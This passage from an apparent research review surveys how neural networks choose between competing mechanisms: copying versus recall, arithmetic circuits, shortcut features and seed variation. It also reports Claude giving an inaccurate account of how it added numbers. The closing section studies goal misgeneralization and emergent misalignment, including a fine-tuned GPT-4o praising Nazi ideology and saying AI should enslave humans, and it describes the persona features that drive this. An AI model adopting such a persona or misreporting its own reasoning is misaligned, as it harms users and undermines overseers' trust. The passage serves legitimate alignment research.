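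The heads therefore suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is true, but they can still make a model more factual. Suppose copying gives "Indonesian" a logit of 15, memory gives "English" 13, and "the" gets 11. The suppressing heads normally subtract 1 from the copied word's logit.

| Strength of the suppressing heads | Indonesian | English | the | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 15 | 13 | 11 | Indonesian |
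| Normal | 14 | 13 | 11 | Indonesian |
| Five times normal | 10 | 13 | 11 | English |

Memory contributes 13 to "English" in every row. The heads change the answer without containing information about the fact or comparing the two routes. If memory had contributed only 9 to "English", strengthening the heads would have produced "the" instead.

Some of GPT-2's apparent recall was probably copying from another part of the prompt. In 62% of its prompts, the subject's name contained the right answer, as "Microsoft Office" contains the name of the company that makes it. With the heads' attention raised to ten times its normal level, GPT-2 gave the right answer on 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. On 45% of the others, it gave neither the fact nor the false answer. The difference was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, which suggests that the larger model relied more on stored facts.

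A component can therefore change the outcome without selecting between routes. To select, it would have to respond to some sign of which route was right, as the gate does in Erickson and Kruschke's model of rules and exceptions. Copy suppression is closer to the dual-route cascaded model of reading, which has no such selector. Campregher and colleagues could distinguish selecting a route from merely changing the outcome because they varied whether the statement was true and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

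### Wording, subject and model

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that without the false statement, GPT-2's top answer was correct for only 5,179 of the original 10,000 prompts. On the rest, copying is poor evidence that the prompt overrode a memory, because GPT-2 may not have known the fact. The main result held when they kept only the prompts that GPT-2 could answer, with the model still copying the false answer about 95% of the time.

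Copying depended heavily on the repeated sentence. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the unfinished sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 gave the fact about half the time with no change to its heads. Campregher and colleagues varied the form of each sentence separately. One form began with the subject, as in "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google."

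| Form of the two sentences | Factual answers, normal GPT-2 | Factual answers, heads' attention multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 4.1% | 50.3% |
| Both with "Consider" | 0.5% | 29.0% |
| First with "Consider", second plain | 21.9% | 76.5% |

The facts and the false statements were the same in every row. A match between the sentences evidently makes the model more likely to continue the pattern, as induction heads do. Even changing the opening word affected how often GPT-2 gave the fact. It did so 1.9% of the time with "Review" in place of "Redefine", and 6.4% with "Assess".

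The topic of the prompt also affected which heads mattered. One head in Pythia-6.9B favored the prompt's answer when the answer was a location and the remembered fact when the answer was a language. Its credit averaged close to zero over all the prompts, so a researcher ranking heads by that average would have dismissed it.

Dotsinski and colleagues found much weaker specialization in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model about the size of Pythia-6.9B. They disabled the head that most favored copying and strengthened the two that most opposed it, but these changes only raised factual answers from 15% to 22%. Llama may spread the work over more heads, or logit attribution may have missed the important ones. The method is less reliable in early layers. Also, about half the size of both answers' logits appeared only in Llama's last layer, which the researchers could not explain.

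### Two paths to one sum

Arithmetic is another task where a model might use multiple mechanisms, since it could remember a sum, calculate it or combine partial clues. Researchers traced how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They followed features, patterns of activity in the model that respond to recognizable properties of the text.

One path estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. A second path uses only the last digits. It in effect stores the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

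These parallel paths are better described as two parts of one mechanism than as competing mechanisms, because neither can produce 95 alone. If the last-digit path failed, the model should give answers of about the right size with the wrong final digit.

The last-digit path also works in text that contains no explicit sum. Its feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. The year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

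Suppressing the 6-and-9 feature had little direct effect on the predicted year. It changed the answer mostly by affecting later features. Logit attribution counts only direct contributions, so it would have greatly underestimated this feature's effect.

When someone asked Claude how it got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers found no such procedure in its activity. The model had learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but had learned to add in some other way. Its account was therefore poor evidence about which mechanism produced the answer. Rickard also asked people whether they had calculated or remembered their answers, but he could check their reports against their response times.

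### Rules of thumb or rotation

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules. They examined four models, including Llama3-8B. On 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each raises the right answer's logit a little, and together they make 158 the most likely answer.

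About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic, and 91% of these neurons matched one of the patterns the researchers had defined. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on problems that did not fit it. Because each problem fits several patterns, the remaining neurons could often still produce the right answer.

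Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism. They examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 of training, the earliest that was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. At every stage, removing 25 neurons per layer that matched a problem reduced accuracy almost to zero. This is good evidence against a backup mechanism that could do arithmetic without those neurons. It doesn't rule out a different mechanism before step 23,000, or one that used the same neurons.

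Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, offer a more unified explanation. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models represent a number a by a itself together with

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each value of T works like a clock with T positions, and the models add by rotating around these clocks, as Nanda and colleagues' small network did. Each clock gives different information about the sum 36 + 59.

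| Positions on the clock | 36 | 59 | Sum | Information about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | it is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | its last digit is 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | it is 95, if the reading is precise |

Neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the 100-position clock, so a small error could turn 95 into 94, but they are 36 degrees apart on the ten-position clock. Combining a rough position on the large clock with a reliable last digit from the small one would work much like the two paths in Claude.

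Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the representation by running GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, then patching in activations for the original number. The original number's real activations raised the logit of the original answer by up to 8.34. Activations reconstructed from only the nine quantities in the formula raised it by up to 7.21, while those reconstructed from powers of the number raised it by at most 3.09. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers together, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

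However, the researchers could not isolate the step that performs the rotation. They also found weaker evidence for the mechanism in Llama than in GPT-J, and they suggest that it may be only one of several methods a model uses. Llama was still better at addition, getting 98.0% of the sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J.

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest, and both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is described as following a rule of thumb in one account and as reading a ten-position clock in the other. The accounts differ mainly on whether these neurons depend on a shared representation of the sum or work as largely independent rules. The patching results favor a shared representation, at least for addition of small numbers. A neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 is harder to explain as reading a clock,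 since a 100-position clock can't distinguish that range from 50 to 80.

Removing neurons won't easily show whether they read a shared ten-position clock or act as independent rules. If each neuron reads a small part of the clock, disabling it will mainly harm certain sums, as disabling an independent rule would. A better test would be to disturb the clock and leave the neurons alone. If the models depend on the clock, they should get the last digit wrong across all kinds of sums while keeping the size of the answer about right.

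### A direction between recall and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a more general control over whether a model remembers or reasons. They gave models one set of questions that called mainly for recall, such as the capital of the United States, and another that called for reasoning, such as (5+2)×3. They averaged the activations at the last token of each question and subtracted:

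direction = (average for reasoning questions) − (average for recall questions)

They did this in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Questions that the language model GPT-4o scored as requiring more reasoning lay further along the direction. The correlation was 0.84 in Llama3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B. Programming problems, which need both abilities, fell near the middle.

Hong and colleagues then moved the activations along this direction while the models answered. Moving them toward the reasoning side improved performance on reasoning questions, and moving them toward the recall side improved it on recall questions. Position along the direction therefore affects how a model answers, in addition to differing between the two kinds of question.

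This is weaker evidence that the direction switches a model between two routes. The researchers chose which way to push based on the type of question, after tuning the strength of the push on separate questions. The recall and reasoning questions also had different answers and usually different subjects. A model might, for example, do better by treating a question more like mathematics, without suppressing a remembered answer.

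*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) shows how easily other differences between the questions can produce such a direction. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, Nabi compared 200 mathematics problems with 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction classified 99.75% of them correctly, but a classifier that used only the words in each question classified 96% correctly. Hong and colleagues did have some evidence that wording wasn't the explanation, since the same direction separated questions in English and Chinese and in several subjects. Even so, nearly perfect separation doesn't show that the direction measures reasoning.

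Nabi also examined the model after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. A newly calculated direction still separated the questions almost perfectly, but it averaged about 63 degrees from the old one. A direction found before training may therefore be a poor guide to the same distinction afterward. Nabi did not test whether either direction changed the model's answers, so the study doesn't show that the underlying mechanism had changed.

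### Altered versions of familiar problems

A better test would use questions on which recall and reasoning give different answers. Altering a familiar problem can produce such a question. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. If the puzzle is changed so that the bat costs exactly $1, the ball costs 10 cents. A model that recalls the original answer will give 5 cents, and one that works out the new version will give 10.

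A model that answers 5 cents to the altered problem is probably relying on the familiar version, while one that answers 30 cents may just have miscalculated. A drop in accuracy on altered problems does not distinguish these errors, and it could also occur because the altered problems are harder. Researchers therefore need to record how often the model gives the old answer and compare its accuracy on altered problems with its accuracy on equally difficult problems that have no familiar version.

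Earlier experiments found that language models often depended on familiar patterns. Hong and colleagues cite tests in which models had to reverse sequences of words or shift letters along the alphabet, and did worse when the required pattern was uncommon. Nabi cites Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who found that models trained on statements like "A is B" often failed to infer "B is A". Rickard's participants also struggled when he reversed the arithmetic problems they had practiced.

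Those experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current reasoning models, which are much more capable. Researchers could test whether a current model is recalling or reasoning by applying Hong and colleagues' intervention to altered problems. If the direction controls the choice, moving the activations toward recall should make the model answer 5 cents more often on the altered puzzle, and moving them toward reasoning should make it answer 10 cents more often. A general loss of accuracy in one direction and a gain in the other would not be enough evidence, because the intervention could just be making the model worse or better at arithmetic.

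## Same training performance, different behavior on new inputs

Researchers can also study competing mechanisms by training many copies of a network and comparing their behavior, without examining their internals. If copies with the same design, training set and test score give different answers to new kinds of inputs, then the training data did not determine which mechanism would control those answers.

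### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small output layer.

All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary new pairs of sentences, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of pairs on average. But when the two sentences shared their words and the second didn't follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The size of this spread depended on the type of sentence.

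| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would score 50% on this test, so the copies near 0% must have been following the word-overlap shortcut almost every time. Even the best copies did only modestly better than guessing on swapped subjects and objects, so none had fully learned the difference. Every copy failed on passive sentences, so chance affected the outcome only for some kinds of sentence.

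McCoy and colleagues suspected that many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and that small random differences determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later result by Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues that supports this. The copies that did well on misleading overlap and those that did badly lie in separate basins (regions of low loss), with higher loss between them.

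Differences between copies don't show that any one copy contains two mechanisms. A copy that scores 0% and a copy that scores 66% might each have a single mechanism, or both might have the same two at slightly different strengths. The evidence about single BERT models comes from pruning, which found subnetworks that behaved differently but shared a heuristic core.

### Runs that never settle

An intermediate score can also come from a network that keeps changing. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to form English questions, using 50 random seeds for each training set. All of them formed ordinary questions perfectly. The runs with stable accuracy ended at either 0% or 100% on sentences where the main-verb rule and the first-auxiliary rule give different questions. Other runs swung back and forth between the two rules during training.

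The researchers tested each run every 2,000 steps and measured its instability as

instability = average of |accuracy at this test − accuracy at the previous test|

A run that alternated between 20% and 80% would have an instability of 0.6. Anyone who tested it at only one step might conclude that it mostly followed one rule or mostly the other, depending on the step.

Averages over a few runs can also mislead. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained transformers to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At some network sizes, the runs split into successes and failures. Suppose 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at a larger one. The most common outcome changes from failure to success, and a researcher with one run at each size could see what looks like a sudden new ability, although the success rate rose by only 20 percentage points.

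### Networks that memorize the same labels

Copies of a network can disagree even more when there is no rule to learn. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) randomly assigned each of 50,000 images one of ten labels, then trained 20 networks on the same labeled images. These networks differed only in their starting weights. They trained another 20 networks on the true labels.

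The networks trained on random labels came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, they became more confident as training went on but also disagreed more with one another, though somewhat less than if each had picked its answers independently. Disagreement stayed low among the networks trained on true labels. The memorizing networks would have agreed on new images if they had all given each one the label of the most similar training image, using the same measure of similarity. Memorized examples therefore don't determine what a memorizing mechanism will do on new inputs.

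The networks also did not store each label separately. The number of times a network had to see each image to get 95% of the random labels right was roughly

34.7 + 75,000 / (number of images)

This gives about 59 viewings per image with 3,125 images but only 36 with 50,000, although the extra images contained no information about the others' labels. Attri and Guth ran each setting only once and don't know why the number of viewings per image fell. The total amount of training still grew with the number of images.

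Networks that disagree on new inputs may therefore have memorized their training examples. But agreement is weak evidence that networks have learned the right rule, since all 100 copies of BERT gave the same wrong answer to most of the passive sentences.

### Withholding a combination of features

Leaving one combination of features out of training is a more direct way to distinguish rules from stored examples. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) adapts such a test from psychology. Suppose green objects are "daxes" and purple objects are "feps", whatever their shape. The learner never sees a green circle in training and then has to name one.

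| Training examples | Answer from a rule | Answer from similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Green diamond = dax, purple diamond = fep | dax | dax |
| Green diamond = dax, purple circle = fep | depends on whether the rule uses color or shape | dax or fep |
| Green diamond = dax, purple circle = fep, purple diamond = fep | dax | dax or fep |

The last row separates the two kinds of learner. Feps now include both a circle and a diamond, so shape can't define a fep, and the simplest rule uses color alone. A learner that compares the green circle with stored examples still has a tie, because the green circle shares its color with the green diamond and its shape with the purple circle. Adding the purple diamond doesn't break the tie, since it shares neither.

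In the first row, both learners say "dax", which gives a baseline for how well the learner has picked up color at all. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore calculated

reliance on examples = accuracy with the first training set − accuracy with the last

A learner that follows the rule scores 0. In the second training set, color and shape predict the labels equally well, so training on it shows which feature the learner picks up more easily.

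In one application of the test, a network classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and the word "film" was the irrelevant feature. When no training review contained "film", the network classified 84% of the withheld kind of review correctly. When "film" appeared in some training reviews of the opposite sentiment, accuracy fell to 30.1%, giving a score of 0.54. However, a learner with evenly balanced examples should get about 50%. The network also learned "film" much more easily than sentiment, which probably explains part of the drop.

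Photographs of faces gave clearer evidence, because the networks relied on examples even when the two features were about equally easy to learn. As a result, networks could do better with less varied data. With training sets of the same size, they correctly identified the sex of blond men 75% of the time when the set had no blond people, but only 60% when it included blond women.

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of withheld combination to compare learning in the weights with learning from the prompt. Small transformers followed the rule completely when they learned the labels in their weights, but divided their answers evenly between the two similar examples when they had to learn the labels from examples in the prompt.

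This is surprising if you assume that models memorize when they learn in their weights and generalize when they learn from the prompt. In-context learning can handle new labels by comparing the question with each example, but it can also follow rules. When learning from examples in the prompt, a language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule, while one with 1 billion behaved almost exactly as if it were comparing examples. Small transformers also followed the rule in context after training on prompts that required doing so.

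The two studies disagree about learning in the weights, since the review and face networks relied on examples. Chan and colleagues used a different network design and artificial features that were equally easy to learn, and either could explain the disagreement. The test also measures a pattern of answers rather than a mechanism, so, as with human extrapolation, a learner that only stored examples would appear to follow the rule if its measure of similarity ignored shape.

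### Refitting the last layer

Some evidence from new inputs does concern a single network. Waterbirds is a dataset of artificial images made by pasting photographs of birds onto separate backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in 95% of the training images the background matches the bird. A network can therefore do well by detecting water, but it will make mistakes on mismatched images. Researchers call the background a spurious feature and the bird the core feature. They usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

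In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of these images with different proportions of matching backgrounds. They then tested the networks on the usual images and on birds against a plain gray background.

| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, usual images | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
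|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks could recognize the birds almost equally well in every case, but the background often outweighed the bird when the two conflicted. The logits for a whole image were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, which is good evidence that a single network used both features and that their effects were additive.

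To reduce the network's reliance on the spurious feature, the researchers froze the earlier layers and replaced the last layer, which turns features into logits. They trained the new layer on a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The same procedure raised it from 46.9% to 88.3% for classifying hair color in celebrity photographs, and from 55.6% to 70.1% for detecting toxic online comments. The earlier layers had already extracted enough information about the core feature to allow these gains, but the original last layer had given the spurious feature too much weight.

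The bird networks were pretrained on a large image collection, so they may have been able to recognize birds before they saw any Waterbirds images. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When each digit was always paired with the same class of picture in training, the networks followed the top digit and scored 0% on images with the pairing reversed. A new last layer could still classify the bottom picture accurately if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. When the pairing held in only 99% of training images, a new last layer could classify the cars and trucks too.

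A new last layer works like a probe, so its success on the bottom half doesn't show that the original network used the information there. The results on gray backgrounds are better evidence of what the network used, because they came from the original last layer. But removing a feature isn't always neutral. For example, a blank top half looks more like a 1 than a 0, since a 1 has fewer white pixels.

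Refitting the last layer can also have little effect on the balance between mechanisms. Many image networks classify objects by texture rather than shape. When shape and texture conflicted, a standard network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new last layer on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023) tested last-layer refitting on medical images and found that it could improve results for the worst-performing group but left networks susceptible to spurious features.

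Researchers had also reported gains from refitting on data as unbalanced as the original training set, which was hard to explain. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of the training and refitting sets and found no real gain unless the refitting set was more balanced than the training set. Earlier methods had improved the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images the network got wrong. A refitted network's worst-group accuracy was close to that of a network trained from the start on data with the same balance. Refitting therefore weights each feature according to the refitting data and does not in itself favor the core feature.

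### Ease of extraction and predictiveness

A network that can learn either of two features can rely on one of them more than its ability to predict the training labels justifies. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied how well the background of an image predicted the type of bird, while the bird itself stayed 99% predictive. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on images with mismatched birds and backgrounds fell far more than a statistically ideal classifier's would have.

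Predictiveness therefore only partly explains which features networks use. The researchers proposed that networks also tend to rely on features that are easy to extract, and they created artificial data to vary the two properties separately. They made one feature easier to extract by multiplying its values, so that it accounted for more of the variation in the input. When they amplified a less predictive feature enough, networks relied mainly on it. Similarly, in images of a circle and a square whose colors indicated the label, networks relied too much on the color of the larger shape even when it was less predictive.

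For a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, their mathematical analysis implies that the feature with the larger value of

a × μ

has more influence. Here a is the amplification, and μ is the distance of each class's average from the boundary between the classes, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The less predictive feature should therefore prevail once its amplification is more than 1.24 times as large. The analysis depends on several approximations and predicts the direction of the bias but not its size.

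Ease of extraction had no such effect in the analysis of linear networks, which have no ReLU or similar step, and these networks showed little bias in experiments. A measure of ease can also miss a shortcut in a nonlinear network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes an image task with two shortcuts, one that networks learned faster than the correct feature and one they learned more slowly. The measure detected only the one learned faster.

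Correlation can also mislead because a single correlation doesn't show whether a combination of features is missing from training. In the example with daxes and feps, suppose half of the feps and none of the daxes are circles. The correlation between shape and label is 0.58. It is also 0.58 if 82.5% of the feps and 25% of the daxes are circles, but then the training data includes green circles. Dasgupta and colleagues found that networks did much better on the critical combination in the second case.

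### Simplicity and the amount of data

Another proposal is that networks favor simple solutions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare a learner to someone who has to send the training labels to another person in as few bits as possible. The sender can first describe a way to predict the labels and then correct its mistakes:

total cost = cost of describing the predictor + (number of examples) × (cost of corrections per example)

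The test used colored images of handwritten digits, each with a small watermark at the edge. Networks had to tell whether the digit was above or below 5. Color was a simple but unreliable clue, while the digit's shape was reliable but more complicated. The watermark could help identify where an image came from, and so which clues to trust, but a network had to memorize many patterns to use it.

Suppose the color predictor needs 100 bits plus 0.3 bits per example for corrections. The shape predictor needs 1,000 bits plus 0.1 bits per example, and a predictor that also uses the watermark needs 10,000 bits and no corrections.

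| Training examples | Color | Shape | Shape, color and watermark | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,100 | 10,000 | color |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | 2,000 | 10,000 | shape |
| 100,000 | 30,100 | 11,000 | 10,000 | all three |

As the training set grows, the network tends to rely first on the reliable feature and then on a complicated predictor that may fail on images from a new source. Limiting the data can therefore sometimes keep the network from relying on unreliable clues. In modular addition, by contrast, networks tend to learn the general rule when the training set is above the critical size.

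Marty and colleagues tested the switch from color to shape and the switch from shape to the watermark in separate experiments. Adding noise to the color made networks stop using it with less data, and increasing the number of watermark patterns meant networks needed more data before they used them. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. A prediction based on simplicity alone would have been wrong whenever there was enough data to justify a more complicated predictor.

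The theory predicts a sudden switch, but real networks changed gradually and could use both features near the switching point. The researchers also estimated each feature's complexity from how much data a network needed to learn it. This makes the theory less independent of the behavior it predicts, although they trained separate networks for these estimates.

### Variety, frequency and training time

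In Qin and colleagues' question-formation experiments, which rule prevailed depended strongly on the statements the networks had to copy unchanged. Some statements, such as "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", have a clause between the subject and its verb. When none of the copied statements had such a clause, all 50 networks failed to learn the main-verb rule. When all of them had one, most networks learned the rule. With a mixture, the outcome could depend on the random seed.

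Variety in sentence structure evidently helps a network settle on a general rule, while the frequency of each kind of sentence affects which rule it is. When every copied statement contained the extra clause, networks trained on fewer than five different structures applied the main-verb rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, networks reliably adopted the main-verb rule for all sentences. But when only 1% of the copied statements had the extra clause, increasing the variety within that 1% made networks settle on the first-auxiliary rule instead.

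Longer training may also predict which rule a network uses on new inputs. Shikhar Murty and colleagues found that transformers could switch to the main-verb rule long after their accuracy on ordinary questions had stopped improving. Qin and colleagues attribute this delay to training data that mixes sentences favoring each rule, since networks trained on only one kind learned a rule without a gradual switch. But some of Qin and colleagues' runs were still changing rules late in training, and Gibson and colleagues' networks could show the opposite change, generalizing to new chains for a time before memorizing the training chains.

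Extra training may also have little effect on a shortcut that formed early. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports that the contribution of spurious features to the logits levels off much sooner than that of core features, and argues that the early advantage affects the network throughout training. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that networks relied less on spurious features when trained with larger learning rates.

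## Hidden misbehavior as a second mechanism

A model can behave well in ordinary tests and still be disposed to misbehave under other conditions. This misbehavior might come from a separate mechanism that produces the same outputs as the intended one throughout training but different outputs on other inputs, as the first-auxiliary rule does in question formation. It might also come from a single disposition that some contexts bring out more than others.

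### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

Early evidence came from video games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, where the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles on the way. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

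"Go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward on every training level, so a level with the coin somewhere else is a conflict input. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behavior. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. Mazes required more variety in training, because agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in the upper right corner kept relying on its usual location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

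These failures don't show whether the agents had also learned to seek the coin. An agent that can't see the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, and Langosco and colleagues' agents missed it somewhat less often than such an agent would. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. This is weak evidence that the coin attracted the agents, because the trained agent might only have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

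There is better evidence that one system can learn two substitutes for the same goal. Langosco and colleagues' agents had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward to help train the actor. In CoinRun, the actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to associate reward with a location. The critic doesn't choose moves, so only the actor's substitute governed the agent's behavior.

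In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for both goals inside a network trained on mazes with the cheese near the top right corner. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separated, and it reached the cheese in about 71% of them. The researchers could predict its choice 82% of the time from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the paths separated.

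Halfway through the network, 11 of its 128 channels (grids of activations that cover the maze) tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move where the paths separated changed 40% of the time, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single activation often sent the agent toward the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network probably also tracked it in other ways.

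This is good causal evidence that the network had a mechanism for seeking cheese, even though it sometimes went to the corner instead. Mini and colleagues did not find a similar mechanism for seeking the corner. The network might have one, or it might have a general tendency to move up and to the right that a strong enough signal from the cheese overcomes.

### A narrow fault that spreads

Language models can also learn more than their training examples require. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reviews that result and adds new experiments.

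"Emergent Misalignment" (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. On a broader set of 48 questions, the rate was only 6%. GPT-4.1, a later model, gave misaligned answers about half the time after the same fine-tuning.

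Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code itself. They distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the misconduct is diffuse and doesn't serve any particular goal.

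Even so, the training data leave open a similar choice between two solutions.

| Prompt | Narrow solution | General solution |
|---|---|---|
| A request for code | insecure code | insecure code |
| "How do I make a quick buck?" | ordinary advice | harmful advice |

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the comparison showed that the solutions correspond to different directions in a model's activations, and that fine-tuning produces the general one by default. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* adds that the general solution consistently reached a lower loss on the narrow data. Since training reduces loss, it should favor the general solution, much as it favors the more efficient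 circuit in modular addition.

The contents of the dataset may also matter. A narrow solution must produce insecure code without changing the model's other behavior, but when the dataset contains only insecure code, preserving that other behavior doesn't reduce the loss. If the model already has a general tendency that makes insecure code more likely, strengthening that tendency is enough to reduce the loss.

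Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a tendency in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf had the model read the same responses after descriptions of the speaker as reckless or cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences for medicine, finance, sports and code overlapped far more than expected by chance. Removing the directions of these differences from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

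Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow fault. If an independent narrow solution had been easy to learn, the model should have learned it once the general solution was unavailable. Nadaf tested only one model, but the result agrees with Soligo and colleagues' conclusion that narrow misalignment is harder to produce than general misalignment.

### Personas inside the model

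In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had already identified a candidate for the general tendency. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning, then tested the effect of strengthening each of the 1,000 whose activity had increased most.

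Ten features had the most control over misconduct. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and to prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by having it play a character. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misconduct in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm or deliberately bad advice.

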